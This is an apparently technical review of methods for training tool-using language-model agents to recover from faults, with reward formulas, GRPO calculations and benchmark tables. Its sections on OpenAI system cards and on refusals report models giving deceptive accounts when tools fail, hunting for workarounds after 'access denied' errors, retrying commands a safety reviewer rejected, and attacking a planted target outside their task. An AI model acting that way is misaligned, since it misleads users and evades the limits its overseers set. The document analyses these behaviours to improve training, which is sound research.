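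This reward still depends partly on luck. If a lookup times out twice and works on the third try, the agent loses half its reward for making the same call three times, even though retrying was right. The penalty also wasn't enough to prevent repetition. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues report that training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations, with a repetition rate above 80%, unless the optimiser also kept the model close to its starting point.

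A bigger problem is that the agent in the third rollout would earn the same 0.20 if it told the customer that the refund had gone through, or if it gave up without trying the refund tool.

### What the training achieved

Untrained models usually recover from faults too seldom for reinforcement learning to have much to reinforce. One solution is to train them first on examples of recovery. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues instead kept a block of recovery advice, called Bayesian Tool Memory, in the prompt during training. It contains substitute tools, rules, and estimates of how often a rollout still succeeded after each combination of tool and error. For example, if 12 of 20 such rollouts succeeded, a uniform prior gives (12 + 1) / (20 + 2) ≈ 59%. This is the success rate of the whole task, so it does not show how often a retry works.

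The table gives pass rates on the 402 retail tasks held out from training. The two right-hand columns use the 40% fault setting.

| Model | Trained on faults | Memory in prompt at test | No faults | Faults, original tools | Faults, five extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | No | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | No | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | Yes | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
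| Qwen3-4B | Yes | Yes | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | No | 58.3% | 33.3% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | No | 56.8% | 37.4% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | Yes | 57.2% | 39.3% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | Yes | 59.4% | 41.4% | 44.6% |

With the original tools, training alone adds 6.3 points for the smaller model and 4.1 for the larger. Once the memory is in the prompt, training adds only 3.9 and 2.1. Each model was trained only once. Repeating the test changes the smaller model's scores by only one or two points, but it does not measure how much scores would differ between training runs. That difference could easily be larger than a gain of two to four points.

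The prompt's advantage also depends partly on feedback that a real shop often lacks. During the test, the memory updates its statistics after every task, using the benchmark's check of whether the task succeeded. On all 1,339 retail tasks, including those used for training, freezing the statistics lowered the untrained model's pass rate from 41.6% to 37.8%. Most of the benefit came from the rules and the list of substitutes, which on their own raised the rate from 23.2% to 33.7%. The statistics alone raised it only to 24.9%.

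On the same 1,339 tasks, ordinary GRPO training without the memory left the pass rate under faults almost unchanged, at 23.0%. The pass rate without faults did not improve either (65.3% before and 64.9% after), so the model may have learned very little, and the result is weak evidence that ordinary training does nothing for robustness. The full method reached 45.9% under faults in this comparison, but it had the memory in its prompt, so its lead over ordinary training overstates the effect of training on faults.

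In the wider test, 69 of the 70 combinations got worse under faults. The exception was Qwen3-8B on a set of 50 airline tasks, where its six-point gain is within the noise. The far larger Qwen3-235B lost 33.5 points on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard.

The untrained 4B model struggled partly because it gave up too soon. In one rollout, it had finished two of a customer's three requests when a lookup returned an error about a missing field, and it immediately transferred the customer to a human. In another, it did the same after a garbled response to its first call. The trained model completed both tasks, although it met different faults. On average, the untrained model took 10.3 steps with faults and 11.9 without. Rewarding completion is a reasonable way to correct this habit, but it doesn't train the model to recognize when it should stop.

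### No reward for stopping correctly

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no term for stopping correctly. They left it out in case it taught the agent to stop too early. They use impossible tasks in training but exclude them from the main test, because the benchmark's scorer counts every unfinished task as a failure. The only instruction to stop is in the memory's rules, under which the agent should hand over once retries and substitutes have failed.

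Comparing rollouts with and without faults makes this gap worse. Bench2Robust runs each task 16 times, eight without faults and eight with them, then compares all 16 rewards. Suppose six of the fault-free rollouts earn 1 and the other two earn 0.2. In the eight with faults, the layer blocks the refund tool, and the agent correctly hands over and earns 0.2. The GRPO formula gives each correct handover an advantage of about −0.77, so the update makes handing over less likely.

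The share of rollouts that ended in a handover nevertheless rose from 23.7% to 33.3% after impossible tasks were added to the training. This is weak evidence of learning, because the later mix contained more tasks that called for a handover.

Scoring only completed tasks also discourages agents from stopping. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes the usual reward for search agents as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so an agent that cannot find the evidence loses nothing by guessing. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should not act, cites an argument by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian that scoring only completion biases agents towards compliance.

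The simplest remedy is a fixed reward r for stopping. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds one to language-model reasoning and uses it to control how often the model abstains. If completing the task earns a reward of 1 and the agent succeeds with probability p, stopping has a higher expected reward whenever p < r. With r = 0.3, an agent that completes a difficult refund 25% of the time would earn more by never trying, so it would get no practice and never improve.

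A training environment can do better, because its injection layer records whether any route remained. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) uses similar information to train tool use. For examples where no tool call is appropriate, it gives a reward of 1 for making no calls and 0 otherwise. A broken refund tool needs a looser rule, since the agent can only discover the fault by trying the tool.

Even a perfectly targeted reward can teach the wrong amount of patience. In the last phase of Bench2Robust's training, 25% of tasks are impossible. Suppose a blocked tool always returns an error, a working tool returns the same error on 26% of calls, and the agent cannot tell the two apart. After one error, the chance that the task is impossible is

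0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.26) ≈ 56%,

and after two errors it is 83%. If only 1% of tasks in deployment are impossible, the same calculation gives 4% and 13%. An agent that learned in training to stop after two errors would then abandon many tasks that it could have finished.

Two question-answering methods use the agent's own rollouts to estimate whether a task is possible. *BAPO* (2026) rewards "I don't know" only if no rollout in the group found the correct answer. *REIN* (2026) penalises that response if another rollout found the correct answer. Neither rule would work unchanged in Bench2Robust, where a success in a fault-free rollout would make a correct stop in a blocked one look premature. All the rollouts being compared would need to have the same tools blocked.

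A group with no successes can also mean that the agent is still too weak for a task that is possible. Rewarding it for stopping could then end its learning. *BAPO* guards against this by sometimes switching the reward off, depending partly on how often the agent answers "I don't know".

### Broken tools in OpenAI's training

OpenAI gave its reasoning model gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it "for honestly admitting it can not complete the task", according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Earlier models had invented information when their tools were unreliable. In some tasks that needed a tool, such as a web browser, OpenAI disabled the tool or made it return error codes. Other tasks lacked something essential, such as network access for a coding job or an image that the user had asked about.

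OpenAI wanted the model to tell the truth when it could not finish a task, whereas the main aim of Bench2Robust is to get the task done despite the fault.

| Test | OpenAI o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses in coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Questions correctly left unanswered (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

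The improvements are large, but the two models differ in many ways, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of this training. The first three tests also closely resemble the training tasks. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, which outside researchers designed. None of the four tests measures how often the model gives up on a task it could have completed.

OpenAI ran a monitor over the reasoning of o3 and gpt-5-thinking in a large set of conversations representative of production use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's.

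Later models kept most of the improvement with broken browsing tools, but it did not extend to every related task. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports deception rates in these tests of 9.4% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for GPT-5.2. On coding tasks, the rate rose from 17.6% to 25.6%. Some of this increase came from attempts to write an entire missing codebase, which OpenAI considers arguably benign.

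In the missing-image test, the rate rose from 34.3% to 88.8% when the prompt imposed a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", and from 34.1% to 54% when the format was looser. A model that may only output an integer has no permitted way to report that the image is missing. Training environments can create the same conflict if the agent can finish only by submitting a completed form.

In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had each new model rewrite the last reply in representative conversations and checked the new replies for deception. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 in some categories and worse in others.

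OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which a task needs web search but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra failed to mention the unavailable tool one-tenth as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Faults and refusals

A tool that refuses a request, for example because the agent lacks permission to see another customer's order, is working as its owner intended. Retrying and switching are good responses to many faults, but after a refusal they can amount to evading a rule.

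Bench2Robust blurs this distinction. One of its random faults is an authentication error with the web status codes 401 and 403. A 401 usually means that the request lacks valid credentials, and a 403 that the server understood the request but refuses it. In Bench2Robust, either error can disappear on the next call, and the memory's first rule is to retry a failed tool at least once. In rollouts with these errors, the memory raised the pass rate from 13.5% to 25.9%, and training raised it further to 36.1%. Some of that improvement may come from agents learning to retry after a refusal.

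Whether the agent should switch tools also depends on why the first one failed. One of the five extra tools identifies the customer by order number when a search by name or email does not work. This is reasonable if the search is down, but if the search failed because the person gave the wrong details, it could let a stranger with an order number pass the identity check.

Two of OpenAI's tests for Astra measure how models respond to refusals. In the first, a reviewing model has just rejected the agent's command as unsafe. The agent may stop or look for a safer alternative, but it fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a gap in the reviewer's configuration. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of rollouts, mostly by retrying, and Astra failed in none. In the second test, the agent meets barriers such as "access denied" errors in simulated office work. Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of rollouts,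 and Astra did so in 19%.

The two tests show that a capable agent often treats a refusal as an obstacle. Neither shows that rewards for recovery caused the behaviour, because the two models differ in too many ways. OpenAI created both tests after Astra's training and ran them without the safeguards used with the released models. The second test covers mainly low-stakes situations.

A boundary may produce no error message. OpenAI also gave models very difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the test infrastructure, outside the assigned task. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of rollouts, while Astra never did. An agent that has learned to try another approach whenever the first one fails also needs to learn which approaches are allowed.

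Training environments can use pairs of tasks to teach an agent when to switch tools and when not to. In both tasks, an order lookup fails and a substitute tool would return the same record. Switching is correct in the task where the server is down, but it is a violation in the task where the agent has no permission to see the record. The verifier should penalise that violation even if the final database is correct. Retrying should not clear permission errors at random. When an error message is ambiguous, the agent needs a way to ask someone and must be rewarded for asking.

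Some of this protection doesn't need training. *AgentAbstain* describes a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian to put a checkpoint before each tool call. The checkpoint would block the call if the agent lacks the necessary authority, then route the case to clarification, further checks or a person.

### How much persistence to reward

An agent that stops at every error is safe but nearly useless, since staff would have to finish its work. How persistent it should be depends on the harm another attempt could do. Repeating an order lookup after a timeout harms nobody. Repeating a payment can charge a customer twice, and retrying a request for a forbidden record may expose someone's data. A single repetition penalty for every kind of call, like Bench2Robust's, cannot account for these differences.

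A better reward function would give the highest reward for completing the task by a permitted route, a smaller one for accurately reporting failure when no such route remained, and none for a false report. The verifier could check the report against the injection layer's log. This reward function would still need testing on both possible and impossible tasks. An agent that stopped at every error could score perfectly on OpenAI's broken-search test. Every task in Bench2Robust's main test has a solution, so that test would not penalize an agent for never stopping.

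## Teaching recovery from repaired examples

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a recovery only if the agent sometimes manages it unaided, and small models almost never recover from some errors. In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) gave models a failed tool call with its error message and asked for a corrected call. Llama 3.1 8B got it right on the first try in 0.7% of cases. If every case were equally hard, about 97% of groups of four attempts would contain no success, so GRPO would have no successful attempt to compare with the failures.

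Developers can instead supply repaired examples, in which a rollout goes wrong and then continues correctly. The difficulty is obtaining correct repairs that the agent can later produce without help.

### Why small models repeat a failed call

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found one reason why small models recover so rarely. Once the history contains a failed call, they become more likely to write the same call again. The study covers six models from four families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and its main tests use a simulated office with 12 tools. Gumaan damaged a correct call, for example by dropping an argument, then compared the model's probability of writing the damaged call before and after adding that call and its error message to the history.

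Among four candidate calls (the damaged one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the damaged call's average probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. If the models had always picked their most likely next token, they would have reproduced the damaged call exactly in 19% of cases after the error and in none before it. The rate after the error was 27% to 43% for the three SmolLM2 models, 3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and zero for the other two.

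To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. This still produced 83% of the increase, so most of it came from the model's tendency to copy the text of the call, not from misreading the error. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not measurably change the probability. Replacing the call in the history with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

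Deleting the failed attempt altogether made the model more likely to repeat it. When Qwen2.5-0.5B worked through 24 office tasks on its own, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of an earlier failure. Deletion raised this to 80%, because a model that always picks the most likely token makes the same choice again in the same situation. Blocking the exact text of failed calls lowered the share to 8%, but the model had not learned what to do instead and still completed only 42% of tasks, as before.

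The effect was smaller in the larger SmolLM2 models, and Gumaan tested nothing above 1.7 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about today's strongest agents. Every failed call was also itself incorrect, unlike a call that times out, which is often right to repeat. Teaching agents never to repeat a failed call would therefore be a mistake.

### Copying a stronger model's repairs

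PALADIN, the method of Vuddanti and colleagues, has a stronger model write the recovery:

1. A program injects failures, such as timeouts and cut-off responses, into rollouts on tasks from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use tasks.
2. It cuts each rollout at the first error.
3. GPT-5 receives the task, the tool descriptions, the history and the error, along with a dictionary of more than 55 example failures and recommended responses. It writes the rest of the rollout and labels the corrective steps "Recovery".
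4. The researchers fine-tune a smaller model on about 50,000 rollouts. Some 80% contain a recovery, and the rest are clean so that the model keeps its ordinary skills.
5. When the trained agent meets an error, a program finds the closest entry in the dictionary, and the agent carries out the recommended response.

The training loss in step 4 is

L = L_SFT + λ · L_rec,

where L_SFT is the usual imitation loss over successful rollouts and L_rec is the same loss over the labelled recovery text alone. The recovery steps therefore count extra, by an amount that λ controls.

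The researchers compiled the dictionary from developer forums, documentation, engineering blogs and academic work. The entry for a 403 error has the agent stop and report that it lacks permission, which is safer than Bench2Robust's advice to retry. The entry for a 500 error has it wait and retry, then give up after three or four attempts. Neither the 500 entry nor the one for timeouts includes a check on whether the first request took effect, so an agent that followed them could refund a customer twice.

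The table shows the share of failures from which each model recovered in the researchers' own test, PaladinEval.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on successful ToolBench rollouts | PALADIN without the dictionary at run time | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
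| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

Consulting the dictionary at run time accounts for 15 to 31 points of the final score. Without this lookup, three of the models still had recovery rates 29 to 40 points higher than after training on successful rollouts, but Llama did not improve. Vuddanti and colleagues also tried training on the failures without GPT-5's repairs. They report, without figures, that the agents learned to retry once and often didn't switch tools when they should have.

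In this experiment, GPT-5 writes the repairs, simulates the tools during the test and grades the rollouts against guidelines that list the expected recovery. A high score may therefore partly mean that the agent has learned to match GPT-5's standard for a good recovery.

The paper reports that PALADIN kept 95.2% of its usual performance on tools that were absent from training, but it doesn't give the scores behind this figure. PALADIN's ability to repair malformed output carried over well to the new tools, and most of the remaining errors involved logins and results spread over several pages. The paper also describes a test on errors missing from the dictionary, but the recovery rates it gives for that test match the main results for all four models, so it is doubtful that they come from a separate experiment.

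### Damaging a correct call

Su and colleagues start from a correct rollout and damage one call. The original call is then the right repair, so they don't need a teacher to supply it.

| Damage | In the refund task |
|---|---|
| Wrong order | The agent tries to issue the refund before looking up the order |
| Redundant call | It looks up the same order twice |
| Missing call | It skips the customer search, so the order lookup lacks the customer's details |
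| Wrong arguments | It sends the order number in an invalid format |

A language model writes the error message and drafts a short diagnosis. Two people spent 18 days editing the diagnoses for about 5,000 training examples.

Su and colleagues then use the examples as an answer key for reinforcement learning. The reward gives credit for a diagnosis that resembles the stored one and for calls that match the correct ones exactly, with deductions for missing or extra calls. If this reward is close to zero, a fallback reward measures how similar the whole response is to the correct one. Four failed attempts can then receive four different rewards, so the optimiser can compare them and training can make progress from a starting point of 0.7%.

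The table gives the share of damaged calls that Llama 3.1 8B repaired in a test set of about 1,000.

| Method | One attempt | Best of three | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.7% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Prompt asking for a diagnosis first | 1.5% | 9.3% | 12.6% |
| Imitation of the repairs | 3.2% | 12.4% | 16.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 20.5% | 26.4% |

Reinforcement learning did best in every column, but the one-attempt and three-attempt results are inconsistent. If each attempt succeeds 4.7% of the time, three attempts can repair at most 14.1% of the cases, but the table reports 20.5%. The single attempt must have been run differently from the others, perhaps with a different method of choosing words. On one attempt, the same training raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 2.4% to 9.3% and that of Qwen3-4B from 9.6% to 14.9%. All three trained models still failed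 most of the time.

Some of the skill carried over to ordinary tasks. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 7.1% for Llama, from 11.0% to 14.9% for Qwen2.5 and from 16.3% to 20.8% for Qwen3.

All four kinds of damage are mistakes by the agent, so the data include no timeouts or other errors that call for simply retrying. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their training data don't cover partial outages or noisy tool outputs. Injecting faults into the environment could supply the missing cases.

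### Giving the agent a hint and then removing it

*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) objects that in both kinds of method, developers prepare the repairs before training, but the agent's mistakes change as it learns. An agent that no longer sends invalid order numbers gains little from more examples of how to correct them. The paper proposes simulating errors inside the reinforcement-learning loop.

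*Agent-Reflex* combines the two approaches, using prepared examples first and then detailed feedback on the agent's own current rollouts. The preparation starts with 557 simulated services, each with 60 tasks, in which an injector replaces 20% of tool results with errors. Nine models, with 4 billion to 284 billion parameters, attempt the tasks. The largest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judges the rollouts together with the environment's verifier and marks the first wrong step in each failed rollout.

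DeepSeek then compares successful and failed rollouts of the same task under the same noise and writes down what the failed agent should have done. This produced 1,170 recovery rules, about two per service. According to one rule for a hotel-booking service, creating a payment link starts a booking but does not mean the customer has paid.

The rules help the agent, Qwen3-8B, to produce its own repaired examples. Suppose a refund call times out and the agent blindly sends it again. The trainer handles this failure as follows:

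1. It restores the shop to the state saved just before the wrong step.
2. It adds the relevant rule to the agent's input, such as "check the order before repeating a refund".
3. The agent continues from there.
4. The trainer keeps the new rollout only if the verifier confirms that the task succeeded.
5. It deletes the rule from the stored input and fine-tunes the agent on what remains.

The last step matters because the deployed agent will not have the rule and must make the same decision from the history alone. If the rule stayed in the training input, the agent could learn merely to follow hints. One weakness is that the saved state predates the mistake, so the agent practises making a better choice but never practises correcting a mistake it has already made, such as a refund that has gone out twice.

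The researchers make two other kinds of example from the same rules. In one, the agent restarts the whole task with the rule visible. In the other, GPT-4.1 plays a customer and phrases the rule as a correction, which stays in the stored input because real customers send such messages. Some of the corrections are deliberately wrong, so that the agent does not learn to obey all of them. The training set contains 54,000 rollouts, including ordinary successes.

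### Feedback on single tokens

Reinforcement learning follows, with faults in a quarter of the rollouts. A single reward for a whole rollout does not show which decision was good, so the researchers add token-level distillation. The agent completes a rollout without any rule. The same model then computes the probability of each token it wrote, once with the rule in its input and once without:

Δ = log π(token | history and rule) − log π(token | history)

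γ = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

The constant β sets how strongly the weight γ changes with the difference Δ. The update raises the probability of every token in proportion to its γ. Suppose β = 1 and the agent has just read a timeout error. If the first token of an order lookup has a probability of 0.2 without the rule and 0.8 with it, its weight is 0.8. If the probability of the first token of a second refund call falls from 0.8 to 0.2 with the rule, its weight is 0.2.

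The weight is never negative, so this part of the update slightly reinforces even the second refund call. Only the ordinary reward can directly make a bad decision less likely. The method adds little compute, since it needs one extra scoring pass and no additional rollouts.

### Scores and ablations

The researchers tested the trained agent on the τ²-bench and VitaBench halves of AgentNoiseBench. VitaBench covers deliveries, in-store services and travel bookings. The table includes two other methods: EnvScaler, which uses the same pool of reinforcement-learning tasks without the recovery rules, and NoisyAgent, which Chen, Cai and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Act under Noise*. All four rows show results for an eight-billion-parameter model.

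| Model | τ²-bench with noise | VitaBench with noise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 4.4 | 12.3 |
| EnvScaler | 27.1 | 9.3 | 18.2 |
| NoisyAgent | 37.6 | 14.2 | 25.9 |
| *Agent-Reflex* | 45.9 | 12.3 | 29.1 |

NoisyAgent still scores higher than *Agent-Reflex* on VitaBench, but its result comes from its own paper, which used a different set-up. Chen, Cai and colleagues report NoisyAgent's average success over four attempts. *Agent-Reflex* uses a stricter score that rejects a rollout if the noise threw the agent off course, even if the final answer was right. The untrained model's scores also differ between the papers; in the NoisyAgent paper they are about 22.7 on τ²-bench and 7.0 on VitaBench. Relative to each paper's untrained model, NoisyAgent gained 14.9 points on τ²-bench and 7.2 on VitaBench, while *Agent-Reflex* gained 25.7 and 7.9. NoisyAgent's lead on VitaBench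 may therefore reflect the scoring more than the training, although comparing gains cannot fully correct for the different measures.

Much of the improvement is in general skill. Without noise, the agent's τ²-bench score rose from 26.2 to 62.1, and the robustness gap grew from 6 points to 16. On VitaBench, the gap shrank from 7 points to about 5. These gaps are approximate because the clean scores do not use the stricter measure.

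The researchers also retrained the agent with one component missing at a time.

| Component removed | τ²-bench with noise | VitaBench with noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 12.3 |
| Rollouts resumed from a saved state | 41.3 | 8.9 |
| Restarts with the rule in view | 42.4 | 10.2 |
| Corrections from the customer | 43.0 | 10.9 |
| Token-level distillation | 43.7 | 9.5 |
| Only the weights γ in the distillation | 44.5 | 10.4 |

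Removing resumed rollouts reduces the gain on τ²-bench the most, but only by 4.6 of 25.7 points. The components may partly substitute for one another, and every version also trains on ordinary successes and uses reinforcement learning. All versions train with injected faults, so the table does not show how much the faults themselves contributed.

### What each method needs from a stronger model

| Method | What other models supply | Source of the correct action | Needed after training |
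|---|---|---|---|
| Vuddanti and colleagues | Repairs, simulated tools and grades | GPT-5 | The dictionary and a program to search it |
| Su and colleagues | Error messages and draft diagnoses | Existing correct rollouts | Nothing |
| *Agent-Reflex* | Environments, rules and customer messages | The agent, with a rule as a hint | Nothing |

PALADIN depends the most on its teacher model, GPT-5. The agent learns to imitate GPT-5's decisions, and because GPT-5 also simulates the tools, the repairs are never tested on a real system. Su and colleagues' method relies much less on another model, but it needs a correct rollout to damage. It does not obviously extend to failures such as a refund service being down, where the right response may be to wait or stop.

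*Agent-Reflex* relies on larger models to diagnose failures and write the rules, because Qwen3-8B was not reliable enough to do so. However, Qwen3-8B writes every rollout it trains on. The verifier filters the repaired examples, so a bad rule at that stage mostly wastes an attempt. Token-level distillation has no such filter, so a bad rule can reinforce the wrong tokens.

This approach looks the most promising for developers of the strongest models, who have no better model to imitate. Their model would have to diagnose its own failures, perhaps by comparing them with its successes, but nobody has tested the method this way at a larger scale. The approach is also harder to maintain than PALADIN. When a service changes, a developer using PALADIN can edit the dictionary, but the rules in *Agent-Reflex* are part of the model's weights, so changing them requires extracting new rules and retraining.

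## How much to break, when, and in which rollouts

Reinforcement learning needs successful rollouts, and injected faults make them rarer. To test how many faults training can tolerate, Wu and colleagues trained versions of a three-billion-parameter model to plan trips with six search tools while between 0% and 10% of tool calls failed at random. They then tested each version with every tool working. Failure rates of up to 5% hardly changed the final success rate. At 10%, the model learned more slowly and erratically and ended with lower scores on every measure. They attribute this to the agent completing too few plans during training to learn what a good one requires. Because they tested only with working tools, the experiment does not show whether training at 10% made the model better at handling failures.

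The 5% limit probably does not apply elsewhere, because faults are unusually damaging in this set-up. A typical rollout has about nine calls, so a 10% failure rate puts at least one fault in 62% of rollouts, compared with 38% at a 5% rate. The agent gets points only when a plan satisfies every rule in a category, so one missing hotel search can lose the agent most of its reward. The error message and the prompt may also discourage retrying. The message describes the tool as unavailable, although the next call would work at least nine times out of ten. The prompt instructs the agent to make a single call per piece of information and to trust whatever the tools return.

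Chen, Nguyen and colleagues trained at a 40% fault rate and still improved performance under faults, perhaps because their reward gave partial credit and half their rollouts contained no faults.

### Spreading faults thinly or concentrating them

A trainer can set both the chance that a call fails and the share of rollouts in which calls can fail. The table shows how the two settings interact if every rollout has ten calls and each call fails independently.

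| Failure rate per call | Rollouts where calls can fail | Calls that fail overall | Rollouts with at least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 5% | 40% |
| 20% | A quarter | 5% | 22% |
| 10% | All | 10% | 65% |
| 40% | Half | 20% | 50% |

The first two rows have the same number of faults, but concentrating them in a quarter of the rollouts leaves many more rollouts fault-free. The last row has twice as many faults as the third and still leaves more rollouts fault-free. A low failure rate in every rollout can therefore remove more easy successes than a high rate in some of them. Concentrating faults also gives the agent practice at recovering repeatedly within a single rollout.

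### Clean and perturbed rollouts of the same task

NoisyAgent, the method of Chen, Cai and colleagues, concentrates its noise in this way and increases it as the agent improves. The noise affects both the simulated customer and the tools' results. Training goes as follows:

1. At first, every rollout is clean.
2. The trainer then perturbs some of the rollouts for each task and leaves the others clean.
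3. It measures the robustness gap, Δ, between the clean and the perturbed rollouts.
4. When Δ for one type of noise falls below 0.05, it applies that noise to more rollouts and makes it harder. Tool faults become more frequent, or the customer becomes more difficult.
5. It never perturbs more than half of the rollouts.

For the refund agent, the trainer might begin by injecting one timeout into each of a few rollouts. Once the agent completes refunds almost as often with a timeout as without one, the trainer adds timeouts to more rollouts and puts more in each.

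A small gap does not always mean that the agent has adapted, because an agent that fails nearly every task has few successes to lose. On the travel-booking tasks, the untrained eight-billion-parameter model succeeded 1.75% of the time without noise and 0.75% with it. This gap of one percentage point is well below the threshold, even though noise removed more than half of the model's successes. In four of the six test domains, the gap was under five points before any training. These figures come from the test noise, but the same thing could happen with the training noise. Dividing the gap by the clean success rate would avoid the problem, although the ratio would be unstable when successes are very rare.

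Chance can also push the gap below the threshold. The paper gives two different batch sizes, and the smaller has 16 tasks with 32 rollouts each. With half of the rollouts perturbed, the trainer compares 256 clean rollouts with 256 perturbed ones. If about half succeed, the standard error of the gap can be as high as 4.4 points, nearly as large as the threshold. Averaging over several batches would make the rule more reliable.

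The rule also cannot start by itself, because without perturbed rollouts there is no gap to measure. According to an appendix, the trainer adds noise each time performance levels off, which may be how the first noise is introduced.

### Comparing rollouts separately or together

Once a task has both clean and perturbed rollouts, the trainer has to decide which ones to compare. Chen, Cai and colleagues compare clean rollouts only with clean ones and perturbed rollouts only with perturbed ones. The advantage of rollout i is

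Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ_clean) / σ_clean for a clean rollout, and

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ_noise) / σ_noise for a perturbed one,

where each mean μ and standard deviation σ comes from rollouts of the same kind. *Agent-Reflex* instead uses a single mean and standard deviation for all the rollouts of a task.

Suppose the agent attempts a refund eight times. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0 in the four clean rollouts, and 1, 0, 0 and 0 in the four perturbed ones. If the clean and perturbed rollouts form separate groups, the mean rewards are 0.75 and 0.25, and both standard deviations are 0.433. If all eight form one group, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

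| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage, separate groups | Advantage, mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three clean successes | 1 | +0.58 | +1.00 |
| One clean failure | 0 | −1.73 | −1.00 |
| One perturbed success | 1 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| Three perturbed failures | 0 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

With separate groups, the update depends most on the unusual results, the refund that succeeded despite a fault and the one that failed without a fault. In the mixed group, a routine refund gets as much credit as a difficult recovery.

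Mixing perturbed and clean rollouts does not teach the agent to avoid faults, since the trainer decides where they occur. In the example, the average advantage is −0.5 for a perturbed rollout and +0.5 for a clean one. An offset of −0.5 makes every action the agent took after a fault slightly less likely, whether or not it was sensible. These effects cancel out over many rollouts, because the probabilities of the possible actions must add up to one, but they cancel only partly over a few, which makes the updates noisier.

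Separate groups also have a drawback, because they are smaller. If the agent succeeds in a quarter of perturbed rollouts, all four perturbed rollouts of a task earn the same reward 32% of the time, and the agent learns nothing from them. With 16 perturbed rollouts, this happens only 1% of the time. *Agent-Reflex* uses eight rollouts per task and perturbs two of them. If grouped separately, those two would earn the same reward 63% of the time at the same success rate. NoisyAgent uses at least 32 rollouts per task, which is enough to split them into separate groups.

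Separating perturbed rollouts from clean ones also magnifies lucky successes. If one of 16 perturbed rollouts succeeds, its advantage within that group is 3.9. In a mixed group with 16 clean rollouts, 12 of which succeed, the same success would have an advantage of 1.2. The larger advantage is useful if the agent recovered skilfully, but harmful if the only fault hit a call that did not matter.

When a fault makes a task impossible, grouping the faulted rollouts separately from the clean ones is clearly better. Bench2Robust mixes the two, which can penalise a correct handover merely because the clean rollouts succeeded. If a task's eight blocked rollouts formed their own group and all received the same partial credit, their advantages would be zero, so the update would neither discourage nor encourage the handover.

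Neither Chen, Cai and colleagues nor *Agent-Reflex* tested one approach against the other. The closest evidence is from *Stratified GRPO* (2025), which trains question-answering agents by comparing rollouts that made similar numbers of searches with one another. The method beat ordinary GRPO by up to 11.3 points on average across seven benchmarks. Search counts are only loosely comparable to faults, because an agent chooses how often to search but not whether a tool breaks.

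### What the noise and the mixing contributed

Chen, Cai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and compared NoisyAgent with several methods that used only clean rollouts. The closest comparison is with GSPO, the method NoisyAgent builds on, which is related to GRPO. The averages below are calculated from the published success rates in six domains, three from τ²-bench and three from VitaBench.

| Model | Training | Without noise | With noise | Robustness gap |
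|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3% | 14.9% | 4.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean rollouts | 28.6% | 22.1% | 6.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | NoisyAgent | 29.9% | 25.9% | 4.1 points |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7% | 21.5% | 7.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | Clean rollouts | 35.9% | 27.5% | 8.5 points |
| Qwen3-32B | NoisyAgent | 37.7% | 32.1% | 5.6 points |

Clean training raised scores both with and without noise, but it raised the noisy scores less, so the gap between the two grew. NoisyAgent raised the noisy scores by another four to five points and brought the gap slightly below its original size.

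To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers retrained the smaller model with one part changed at a time and tested each version on VitaBench's food-delivery tasks.

| Training | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| Noise of fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| No training | 11.75% | 13.75% |

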